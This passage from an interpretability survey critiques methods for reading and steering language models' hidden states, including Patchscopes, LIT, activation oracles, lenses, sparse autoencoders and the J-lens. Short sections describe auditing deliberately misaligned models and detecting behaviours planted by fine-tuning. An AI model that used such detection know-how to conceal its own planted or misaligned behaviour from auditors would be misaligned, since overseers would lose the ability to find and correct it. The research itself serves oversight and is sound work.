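The appendix gives slightly different figures for the last row, 68.9 against 55.7. The significance test was a paired t-test that treated each layer as one observation. Each layer's state is the previous one plus an update, so neighbouring layers are far from independent and the p-values are smaller than they should be. The largest gaps would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

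A bigger problem is that the probe had little chance of succeeding on some relations. If every company has a different CEO and the split puts a company entirely in the test set, the correct label never appears in training, so the probe must fail whatever the state contains. Six of the 12 relations also had fewer than 40 examples. The appendix lists seven more relations, excluded from the main comparison, on which the probe scored zero. They include capital cities, where the Patchscope scored 61.6, and largest cities, where it scored 67.8. These results show a practical advantage of an open vocabulary, but they are weak evidence of how much information a probe could have read with enough data. Phases of matter make a fairer test because their few labels recur. The Patchscope scored 18 points higher there, but the probe scored 11 points higher on superclasses, which also recur.

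The scoring rule favoured the Patchscope too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each source state at every target layer in turn and counted the example as correct if any of the continuations contained the answer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the Patchscope had 28 attempts of up to 20 tokens each, while the probe had one guess. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of hitting the answer by luck, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. Continuations from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true advantage is smaller, but the published averages don't separate this advantage from the effect of the source state.

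Trying several layers had some justification, because leftover placeholder states often make insertion at a high layer fail. Success rates for fixed pairs of layers were highest when the source and target were both in the early to middle range. Choosing one target layer on separate examples, then scoring only that layer, would have dealt with the leftover states without giving the method extra guesses.

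High accuracy on this task shows that the model can reach the answer from the inserted state, but not whether later layers supplied it. The filter makes this ambiguity worse because it keeps only facts that the same model can produce from the subject's name, so in every test example, a state that only identifies the subject could be enough to produce the answer.

### Entity resolution

The third task deals with names that span several tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and used each name alone as the source prompt. The target prompt listed subjects with their descriptions, starting with "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", followed by Samsung and its description, and ended with a placeholder. They inserted the state of the name's last token at the placeholder,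 using the same source and target layer each time, from 1 to 10. They compared the generated description with a short one from Wikipedia using RougeL, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order.

The main example is "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The state from layer 1 or 2 produces a description of a country in the United Kingdom, and the state from layer 3 produces one of a country in Europe. Both fit "Wales" alone. At layer 4 the description is of a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and at layer 5 it is of the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. At layer 6 it names Diana and includes her dates, beauty and humanitarian work. The last token seems to take in the words before it gradually, starting with the nearest. The path also depends on the model. For "Will Smith", Vicuna's descriptions went from the Smithsonian Museum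 to a rock band to the actor, while Pythia 12B's started with the gun manufacturer Smith & Wesson.

Across all the names, the descriptions' similarity to Wikipedia rose for about five layers and then slowly fell. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones. Inserting Vicuna 7B's states into Vicuna 13B generally improved the descriptions, but for Pythia the smaller model did better than the larger one by itself. The comparison included no earlier method, since probes and lenses don't produce descriptions.

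The fall after layer 5 is hard to interpret because the curve mixes several effects. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described rigatoni, then Hilton Hotels, then the socialite, but from layer 7 it wrote things like "Placeholder for a variable or concept". The model is unlikely to have lost the information about who Paris Hilton was. Source and target layers move together, so a later source also leaves more placeholder states unchanged and fewer layers in which to generate a description.

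The rise is better evidence, because the target prompt doesn't contain "Diana", so that word can influence the output only if it had already affected the state at "Wales". However, a model could also guess Diana from "Princess of Wales" alone, since she is the best-known holder of the title. Running the same test on "Catherine, Princess of Wales" would help rule this out. The task can show how much of a name has reached one position by a given layer, but not whether the biographical details are there too.

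### A baseline that reads only the text

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether verbalisers reveal anything about the inspected model beyond what its input shows. They call information privileged if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. If a verbaliser reports that the input mentioned New Zealand, a researcher who already has the input learns little. If it also reports that New Zealand uses the dollar, that fact may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

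Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LIT together with LatentQA, a dataset of questions and answers about hidden states. In LIT, a researcher fine-tunes the verbaliser on such questions and answers and gives it the states of all the tokens in a text at one layer. A Patchscope receives the state of only one token. SelfIE, by Chen, Vondrick and Mao, also inserts a single state into an interpretation prompt, so Li and colleagues describe it alongside Patchscopes and don't score it separately.

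Their baseline was an ordinary copy of the model with no access to hidden states. It received the source text and the question as plain text, for example "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," followed by "The official currency of". They used six of the relations from the Patchscopes paper and two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and scores for LIT and Patchscopes are averages over source layers 1 to 15. As before, a Patchscope scored a point if it produced the answer at any target layer.

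| Relation (examples) | Llama 3: text only | Llama 3: LIT | Llama 3: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (128) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Food's country (36) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
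| Product's company (864) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Star's constellation (176) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The averages give each relation equal weight, although the two athlete relations contain two-thirds of the examples. If each example counted equally, LIT would lead the text-only model 0.71 to 0.66 on Llama 3 and trail it 0.66 to 0.69 on Ministral. Some of LIT's lead on athletes could come from its training to answer briefly, since an untrained chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer.

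The Patchscopes figures are less stable. When Li and colleagues reran the experiment on Llama 3 one input after another instead of in parallel on separate GPUs, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and the score for athletes' sports rose from 0.73 to 0.86. They attribute the change to non-determinism. An 11-point shift in the average is surprisingly large and makes small differences between methods hard to trust. The text-only model's average is still well above both Patchscopes averages.

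This baseline shows that a verbaliser can do well on these relations without privileged information. It doesn't show that the verbaliser didn't use the hidden states, since they were its only source of information about the source text. It is also consistent with the careful version of the Patchscopes claim, that one can decode a fact from a state with the help of later computation. But the scores give no reason to think that the decoded fact reflects anything the inspected model had computed about the subject beyond its identity.

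Rewording the question lowered the accuracy of both methods slightly on average, but one rewording lowered it by as much as 60% on questions about which country a food comes from. When the question included a forceful wrong suggestion, LIT sometimes repeated it. Given the text about the New Zealand coin and told that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel". Moving Llama 3's states into a verbaliser built on Ministral mostly failed, with LIT scoring between 0.00 and 0.20. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tried such transfers only within one model family, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own training may have been inadequate.

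### Recovering the text from the hidden states

A verbaliser could answer correctly by, in effect, recovering the input text and then using it as any language model would. To test whether hidden states contain enough information for this, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct an input from its layer-15 states, using 8.8 million passages from the MS MARCO search dataset. They then gave the reconstructed text to a language model without access to the states and asked it the attribute questions.

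Reconstruction was almost perfect with the states of all tokens, as in LIT. It scored 95.5 for Llama 3 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. With the state of one token, as in Patchscopes, the better of two reconstruction models scored only 13.3. It tended to preserve the structure of a sentence but change the names. For example, it reconstructed "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

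An ordinary Llama 3 answering from the full reconstructions averaged 0.64 over the six relations, the same as LIT. It averaged about 0.31 when answering from the single-token reconstructions, against 0.38 for Patchscopes with every target layer allowed. When Li and colleagues restricted the Patchscope to one source layer and one target layer, which they consider a fairer comparison, its average was about 0.10. They write that inversion always outperforms verbalisation under this restriction, but in their own results LIT at layer 15 scored higher than Llama 3 did from the reconstructions, both on athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58) and on their sports (0.83 against 0.76).

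These results show that recovering the original text from the state and answering from that text would be enough for most of LIT's performance. But LIT may not work this way. A network could map states directly to answers without representing the original wording, and matching accuracy can't distinguish the two methods. The single-token athlete results are also ambiguous. Patchscopes beat the reconstructions by a wide margin on sports, which may be because the state contains something about the athlete besides the words, or because the reconstruction model changed the athlete's name.

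### When the verbaliser and the inspected model know different things

A more direct test needs facts that only the inspected model has learned. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. They fine-tuned the inspected model, but not the verbaliser, on these texts. To test the verbaliser, they gave the inspected model "My name is" followed by a person's name, then gave the verbaliser the resulting states and a prompt such as "The country of origin for".

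The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes, so he may come from France and like skiing. The third uses made-up names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

On Llama 3, LIT named the country correctly for 72% of people in the first version and 3% in the shuffled one. Li and colleagues then took states from the model trained on the shuffled facts and compared LIT's answers with the original, unshuffled facts, and 94% matched. LIT was giving the country that the person's name suggests, even though the inspected model had learned a different one.

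Patchscopes did a little better on the shuffled facts, with 24% on sports and 27% on board games. But both categories have few common answers, and the method again had one attempt for each layer. As a control, Li and colleagues prompted an ordinary Llama 3 with different random seeds, as many times as the verbaliser has layers, and counted a success if any answer was right. It had no access to the hidden states and still got 19% in each category. Repeated guessing can therefore account for most of Patchscopes' apparent ability to read the states.

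In the invented version, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes, although the fine-tuned model could complete sentences about these people, with token accuracies from 50% on board games to 92% on music. Li and colleagues infer that verbalisers may be limited to their own world knowledge. Another explanation is that the information wasn't in the states they extracted. A model that has read only a person's name may not have retrieved their favourite food by layer 15, even if it can do so when a question calls for it. The verbaliser also had to spell out made-up words it had never encountered, which is much harder than choosing between real countries. The shuffled version is therefore more convincing, although it doesn't establish whether the new country was present in the state either.

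Li and colleagues tried to address this with an enlarged set of 200 invented people and at most ten labels for each attribute. A logistic probe trained on layer-15 states scored between 0.18 and 0.38 on people it hadn't seen, while random guessing among ten equally common labels would score 0.10. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the states contain the attributes. When they fine-tuned the verbaliser on 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40, Patchscopes averaged about 0.35 over the six attributes and LIT about 0.24.

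Li and colleagues then replaced the inspected model with one that had learned none of the invented facts. A faithful verbaliser should have scored about zero, but Patchscopes averaged 0.37 and LIT 0.27, both slightly higher than before. The comparison is loose because they describe this second test as using names that the verbaliser knew, but there is still little reason to attribute the earlier scores to the inspected model's states.

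They also adapted entity resolution to the shuffled facts. For most of the first ten layers, a verbaliser without the facts gave the right attribute in 2% or 3% of cases, whether or not the inspected model had them. When both models had the facts, accuracy reached 35%. This shows that having the facts in the inspected model wasn't enough by itself. Their results table leaves out the reverse pairing, a verbaliser with the facts and an inspected model without them, which would be needed to show that having the facts in the verbaliser was enough.

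In one variant, the verbaliser did recover some information from the inspected model. The inspected model was given a description of someone's attributes ending in "Their name is", and the verbaliser, trained on the unshuffled facts, had to give the name. It produced part of the right name in 14% of cases at the last two layers tested, and never the full name. Li and colleagues explain that the inspected model was already about to output the first name, so its late states encoded that token. They add that the logit lens might be better for this purpose. Still, the result suggests that a verbaliser can report something it has not learned when the inspected model is about to output it.

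### Tests of later verbalisers

LatentQA trains verbalisers on questions less factual than those about currencies and constellations, such as how an assistant will express itself, which depends on instructions in the conversation. Pan and colleagues also tested on the same six factual relations, and there the text-only baseline removes most of the evidence that the scores reflect privileged information. Questions about an assistant's future style are more interesting, but a model could answer those too if it had recovered the instructions from the hidden states.

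*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) extends this approach by training verbalisers on a mixture of questions about system prompts, classification tasks and the prediction of surrounding text, with varying numbers of states from varying layers. In some of its tests, the inspected models are fine-tuned, and the oracle has to state information that the activations encode but the context doesn't mention. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models. These tests answer Li and colleagues much better than another score on public facts would, because a perfect reconstruction of the context wouldn't contain the answer, and if the fact is arbitrary enough, the oracle can't guess it from its own knowledge either. Determining whether the inspected model uses that information still requires an intervention.

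The difficulty remains on tests with ordinary text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion as a confound that makes these systems hard to evaluate, since a model could match a true oracle by reconstructing the text and answering from that. Part of the standard training rewards reconstruction, because the oracle learns to predict tokens that come before or after a sequence of activations. The proposed improvements include better conversational data, text generated by the model itself, a stronger injected signal, and states from several layers and positions. Using more states may improve the answers but also worsen the confound, since Li and colleagues could reconstruct a text much better from all its states than from one.

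Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning the activations of Claude models into text without labelled questions and answers. The accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describes how one language model $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a description and a second model $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the two models together to make $R(V(h))$ close to $h$. Unlike accuracy on currencies, this objective depends on the particular activation, so a fluent description that fits many different activations should score badly.

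Good reconstruction still wouldn't answer the criticism. A hidden state is a function of the text the model has read so far. If $V$ recovered that text and wrote it down, $R$ could in principle process it as the original model did and arrive at nearly the same state. Text inversion would then solve the training problem very well.

Anthropic's other test is harder to pass in this way. In an auditing benchmark, AI agents try to find out what is wrong with a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Anthropic's paper reports that agents equipped with the autoencoder beat the baselines and can succeed without the misaligned model's training data. An agent that writes its own prompts already has the text, so a tool that only returned it would add little. The result is therefore more relevant to privileged information than any attribute extraction score, provided that the baseline agents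 could question the model equally freely. But a successful investigation doesn't establish that each description was accurate, because an agent can follow up a vague or partly wrong description with further prompts.

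## Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders as encoders and decoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder turns a hidden state into a description and then rebuilds the state from it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) had already put four simpler methods into a similar two-way form, using numerical scores instead of sentences. An encoder turns a hidden state into scores that a person can read, such as one for each word or concept. The researcher changes one score, a decoder turns the scores back into a hidden state, and the model continues from there. If raising the score labelled "coffee" makes the model write about coffee, Bhalla and colleagues count that as evidence for the label.

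### The common form

Write the hidden state as a row vector $x$. The encoder is

$$z=\sigma(xD),$$

where $D$ has one column for each score and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as a softmax. Each column of $D$ is a reading direction, because the score before $\sigma$ is the inner product of $x$ with that column. A decoder $g$ then maps the edited scores $z'$ to a new state $x'=g(z')$. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the four methods fill in the form as follows ($A$ is the tuned lens's matrix for the layer).

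| Method | $D$ | $\sigma$ | Data for fitting | Way back to a hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $W_U$ | Softmax | None | Pseudoinverse of $W_U$ |
| Tuned lens | $A^\top W_U$ | Softmax | Unlabelled text | Pseudoinverse of $A^\top W_U$ |
| Linear probe | Trained weights $W$ | Sigmoid or softmax | Labelled hidden states | None; add a column of $W$ to $x$ |
| SAE | $W_{enc}$ | ReLU or a variant | Hidden states from unlabelled text | Trained decoder $W_{dec}$ |

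For the lenses, the decoder reconstructs the state $x$ from the scores before the softmax. A vocabulary has many more tokens than $x$ has entries, so these scores normally determine $x$ completely, and an exact pseudoinverse would return it unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues measured the relative error $\|\hat x-x\|/\|x\|$ after encoding and decoding without editing anything. For the logit lens, the error was 0.00005 on Llama 2 7B, but much larger on GPT-2 small (0.22) and Gemma 2 2B (0.52).

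A probe fits only half of the form. A few class scores can't determine a vector with thousands of entries, so there is nothing to decode. Bhalla and colleagues instead used $x'=x+\alpha w$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $\alpha$ a chosen strength. They treated steering vectors in the same way, taking $w$ to be the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without the concept. One could also fit the missing map separately. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes an "encoding probe", which predicts the hidden state from the property, and borrows the idea from neuroscience, where researchers predict brain activity from a stimulus. (In Bhalla and colleagues' terms this would be a decoder.)

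The SAE is the only one of the four that learns both halves together. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs*, steered with the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. These replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which keeps an entry if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, and their training penalises the number of nonzero entries instead of their sum. To edit feature $f$, Jørgensen and Hansen set $z_f$ to a value $\alpha$, decode, and add back the part of $x$ that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, $e=x-\hat x$. Everything else cancels, which leaves

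$$x'=x+(\alpha-z_f)\,w_f,$$

where $w_f$ is row $f$ of $W_{dec}$. So with the error term, editing an SAE feature is ordinary steering along one decoder row, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was.

Without the error term, the edit also replaces $x$ with its reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues note that this made even their smallest SAE edits large. The SAE's round-trip error was 0.38 on Gemma 2 and 1.64 on GPT-2 small. The latter is worse than replacing the state with zeros, which would give an error of 1.

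### Why reading and writing directions differ

Suppose that a hidden state has two entries and a method reads two scores from it, along $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. A researcher who wants to raise the second score might add its reading direction to $x$. That raises the second score by $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$, but it also raises the first by 0.6, because the two directions overlap. Adding $(0,1.25)$ raises the second score by 1 and leaves the first alone. These clean writing directions are the rows of $D^{-1}$:

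$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad D^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The clean edit $(0,1.25)$ is longer than $(0.6,0.8)$, because an edit along the reading direction is always the shortest one that raises that direction's score by a given amount.

When there are more scores than dimensions, it is usually impossible to change one score without changing others. If we add a third reading direction, $(0,1)$, to the example, the edit $(0,1.25)$ also raises the third score by 1.25. The pseudoinverse gives the edit whose effect is closest, in squared error, to raising the second score by 1 and leaving the others unchanged. That edit is $(0.3,0.4)$, which changes the three scores by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. A lens over a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of reading directions in a few thousand dimensions or fewer, so raising the score for "coffee" will always change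 other words' scores too.

The data can cause another problem for probes. Suppose that a concept shifts the average state by $(1,0)$, and that within each class both entries have variance 1 and covariance 0.75. The second entry carries no information about the concept by itself, but it helps predict the noise in the first. The best linear probe therefore subtracts 0.75 times the second entry from the first, which gives it the direction $(1,-0.75)$. Adding this direction to a hidden state would lower the second entry, which the concept leaves unchanged on average. Multiplying the probe direction by the covariance matrix gives a multiple of $(1,0)$ again. Haufe and colleagues (2014) pointed this out for brain recordings, where people had been reading classifier weights as maps of the signal. Jørgensen and Hansen cite them to explain why the decoder's rows, rather than the encoder's columns,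 are the natural choice for an SAE's features.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They built a continuous family of directions,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within classes. A small $\lambda$ gives something close to the best classifier, and a very large $\lambda$ gives $\Delta\mu$ itself. They compared the directions on three models from different families, at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best closer to $\Delta\mu$ than probing did, and across ten layers the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact optimum was less stable. An intermediate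 direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than $\Delta\mu$, but much or all of this gain vanished when the texts for fitting matched the texts for steering. Their directions come from a formula, so the result applies only indirectly to probes trained by gradient descent.

### The experiment

Bhalla and colleagues tested the methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They chose ten simple topics (San Francisco, New York, beauty, football, pink, dogs, yoga, chess, snow and coffee) and 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a holiday. For each topic, they raised the matching score and had the model generate 30 tokens. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic word appeared in the output.

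For the lenses and SAEs, they set the chosen score to a multiple of the largest score in $z$. The right multiple varied widely between methods and models, so they compared interventions by relative edit size, $\|x'-x\|/\|x\|$. Llama 3 8B graded the coherence of the text, and the correlation between its grades and human grades ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text. Gemma 2 had no tuned lens and Llama 2 had no SAE, so the set of methods ranked differs slightly between models.

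The lenses did best on these topics. Among outputs within one point of the model's normal coherence, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed larger edits for reasonable success and gave worse trade-offs between success and coherence. One exception was ReFT-r1, a dictionary trained with labels and designed for steering, which was competitive with the logit lens on Gemma 2. SAE interventions also gave the topic words at most a tenth of the probability that any other method gave them.

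Prompting the model to talk about the topic beat every intervention on the combination of success and coherence, and its success rate approached 100% when the model could write more than 30 tokens. Bhalla and colleagues left GPT-2 small out of this comparison because it can't follow instructions. Prompting also generally did best on three harder targets, religious language, gendered language and writing in French. The logit lens needed a hand-picked list of ten tokens for the first two, and Bhalla and colleagues couldn't apply it to French.

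The lenses did better than the other methods on coherence only because their edits produced the topic word before the damage to the text became severe. Even their smallest edits damaged the text noticeably, so they did badly when coherence was measured against edit size. At high strengths they produced strings such as "coffee shops, coffee shops, coffee shops", which count as successes.

The success measure also favours the lenses. A lens score estimates how strongly a state promotes a particular token, and an edit succeeds if the model produces that token. In a transformer, each layer adds to the hidden state, so a vector that promotes "coffee" at the output will partly survive from a middle layer to the end. On GPT-2 small, lens edits at a fixed strength worked much better in later layers, where less computation remains to disturb them. SAE features, by contrast, are usually labelled from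 the texts that activate them. Bhalla and colleagues blame the SAEs' poor results mainly on these labels, since a feature labelled "references to coffee" may really respond to beans.

Their comparison of directions supports this, because the methods' edits for "yoga" did not all point the same way. The two lenses agreed closely with each other, and probes agreed with steering vectors, which came from the same sentences. SAE edits were somewhat similar to those of the probes and steering vectors, but almost at right angles to the lens edits, even where both kinds of edit made the model mention yoga. Methods that share the formula can therefore find different directions, depending on how $D$ is chosen. For the lenses, $D$ came from the model's outputs, while for SAEs and probes it came from the model's inputs.

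### Control as the test of an explanation

Bhalla and colleagues argue that intervention is a fundamental goal of interpretability. Many people want to understand models to control and align them, yet most methods are designed for either understanding or control, not both. Intervention also provides a way to check an explanation without relying on whether it seems plausible to a human. If a method identifies a state as representing coffee, but strengthening that representation never affects anything about coffee, something is wrong with the explanation.

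But the edit may be at fault rather than the probe's report. In the two-dimensional example, the reading direction $(0.6,0.8)$ gives exactly the right score, but adding it also changes the other score. Bhalla and colleagues' probes classified new sentences with 100% accuracy on every model and topic, yet steered poorly. They attribute this to spurious correlations that the probes learned from the training sentences. That may be true, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest another cause. Bhalla and colleagues used a good reading direction for writing. Either cause could produce a poor result from $x+\alpha w$, so the result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

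Some properties may also have no useful writing direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies probes that predict, before a model answers, whether the answer will be correct. It tests seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights, the difference between average states on successes and failures, and an adapter trained by reinforcement learning. None produced a consistent change in success on new questions, though the evaluations were small. This is not very surprising, because a state can show that a model doesn't know a country's capital without containing any direction that would supply the answer.

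Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested the two properties separately. Using the sentences about Mary and John that Wang and colleagues had used to study GPT-2 small, they checked whether each SAE's features had simple interpretations and whether changing a few of them could change the names or their order. As a benchmark, they built a supervised dictionary. Its feature for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences, so it is closely related to the mean difference. More than 80% of the time, exchanging one such feature for another reproduced the effect of swapping in a real activation from the other sentence. SAEs trained on general text also had many features with clear interpretations, but often 32 or more had to be changed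 to produce a reliable effect. Makelov and colleagues add that, conversely, a dictionary that no human can interpret might still be useful for control.

Successful control can also mislead. Inserting the output vector for "coffee" makes a model write "coffee" whether or not the model uses that vector to represent coffee. The lenses' success therefore shows that their directions affect the output, which their construction nearly guarantees, but it is weaker evidence that a lens reads an unedited state correctly. Intervention is still a stronger check than plausibility alone, but testing a particular reading would require removing or replacing what the lens identifies in a state and seeing whether the expected behaviour disappears.

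### SAE steering since then

AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text, had also reported poor results for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the feature labels were the cause. They matched SAE features of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by checking which features were active most often on posts with each tag. They dropped rare tags, removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all features.

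With these labels, several of the forums gave scores about equal to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes the model through small added matrices. Prompting still scored higher, so the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs "can" outperform simple baselines holds only for some baselines. The LoRA figure is also not quite comparable, because it comes from the original benchmark, whose concepts are more awkward. Prompting improved with the new tags, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that simpler tags can't be the whole explanation, since SAEs mostly closed the gap with prompting on the rating for including the concept. They still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

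*From Input to Output* (2026) also improves SAE steering through better feature selection. It describes each feature by the texts that activate it and the changes it causes, then uses a language model to judge whether the feature looks steerable. On 500 concepts from AxBench, this selection raised the score by 23.2% over no selection, averaged over all the proportions of features one might keep. The gain was 30.5% over a filter based on an automatic estimate of each feature's effect on the output. This implies that the filter alone did slightly worse than no filter. The absolute gain is small because the starting score was only 0.140 out of 2.

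These results make it likely that Bhalla and colleagues' experiment underrated SAEs, whose labels they had described as noisy. Prompting still outperforms SAEs, though, and neither study compares SAEs with lenses, so it is still unknown whether a well-chosen SAE feature would beat the logit lens on coffee and yoga.

### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer lens whose inventors use it both to read and to write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the words that a hidden state disposes a model to say, now or later in the text. A small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and changes the last layer's states at $t$ and every later position $t'$. To first order, a matrix of derivatives describes this effect. The J-lens averages that matrix over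 positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Averaging is meant to remove effects of the state that are specific to one context. A state is read by multiplying it by $J_\ell$, then applying the usual normalisation, unembedding matrix and softmax. Hernandez and colleagues had already used the same kind of averaged derivative for a single relation, such as the one between a musician and the instrument they play.

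The J-lens fits easily into Bhalla and colleagues' scheme as an encoder, with $D=J_\ell^\top W_U$. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, the J-lens needs text but no labels, though the two differ in what they fit. The tuned lens learns to match the model's final prediction, and Gurnee and colleagues found that when a problem has an unspoken intermediate step, it tends to skip that step and give the answer.

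Decoding is less straightforward. The simplest edit adds a token's column of $D$, its J-lens vector $v_t$, to the hidden state. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) also uses this edit to amplify or suppress a concept. The edit writes along a reading direction, with the side effects shown in the example. But because $v_t$ is the average gradient of the token's score (before normalisation), it is also the shortest edit that raises this score on average.

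Gurnee and colleagues replace one concept with another by using a pseudoinverse to write the relevant part of the state as a combination of two J-lens vectors, then swapping the two coefficients. For example, if the vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ and the state is $(1,0)$, the coefficients are 1 and 0. Swapping them changes the state to $(0.6,0.8)$ and the scores from 1 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 1. In a real model, the swap doesn't change any part of the state at right angles to both vectors, but it can still change the scores of other tokens.

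The J-lens has no full decoder, and a state rebuilt from its vectors would be a poor substitute for the original. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states with combinations of up to about 25 J-lens vectors, the combinations never explained more than 10% of the variance. The J-lens therefore works more like an SAE with its error term, in that the researcher edits a small readable part of the state and leaves the rest unchanged.

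That small part strongly affected what Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported. Gurnee and colleagues had the model think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the item's J-lens vector for another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also split ordinary concept vectors, which are similar to the steering vectors above, into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. Using the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, although it held only 6–7% of the variance, while using the remainder at the same size succeeded in 5%.

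This measure has the same bias as the coffee test, because it rewards a token-based lens for producing tokens. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues added the vector for "lightning" during the user's message, the model didn't write the word until it had to say what thought it had detected. They didn't run Bhalla and colleagues' comparison with SAEs and probes, so the J-lens hasn't yet been ranked against those methods.

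The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses, which it finds are largely not used for intervention. That is true of their normal use, but Bhalla and colleagues showed that both can steer a model when a pseudoinverse is added. The J-lens also shares some of their limits. It can only identify concepts that are single tokens, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they just show the model's predicted next word.

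The distinction between the causal J-lens and the correlational tuned lens also needs qualifying. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) proves that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, $J_\ell$ would equal the slope of an ordinary linear regression predicting the average of the present and later final states from $x$. Derivatives and correlations would then give the same matrix, and the two lenses would differ only in what they predict. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, and on Qwen3-8B Yan and colleagues found that the discrepancy grew towards the early layers, where the lens's readouts are also worst.

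The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, requires labels, unlike the J-lens. It averages the derivatives separately over eight clusters of similar states, then weights the clusters so that the lens names the correct intermediate step on a set of solved problems. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the three lenses on models with a hidden behaviour planted by fine-tuning. They extracted the main directions in which the weights had changed and translated them into words. The J++-lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and placed one among its top ten words in 11. The plain J-lens often helped within single layers but rarely when they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many of them.

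## Attribution to inputs, training data and components by the same techniques

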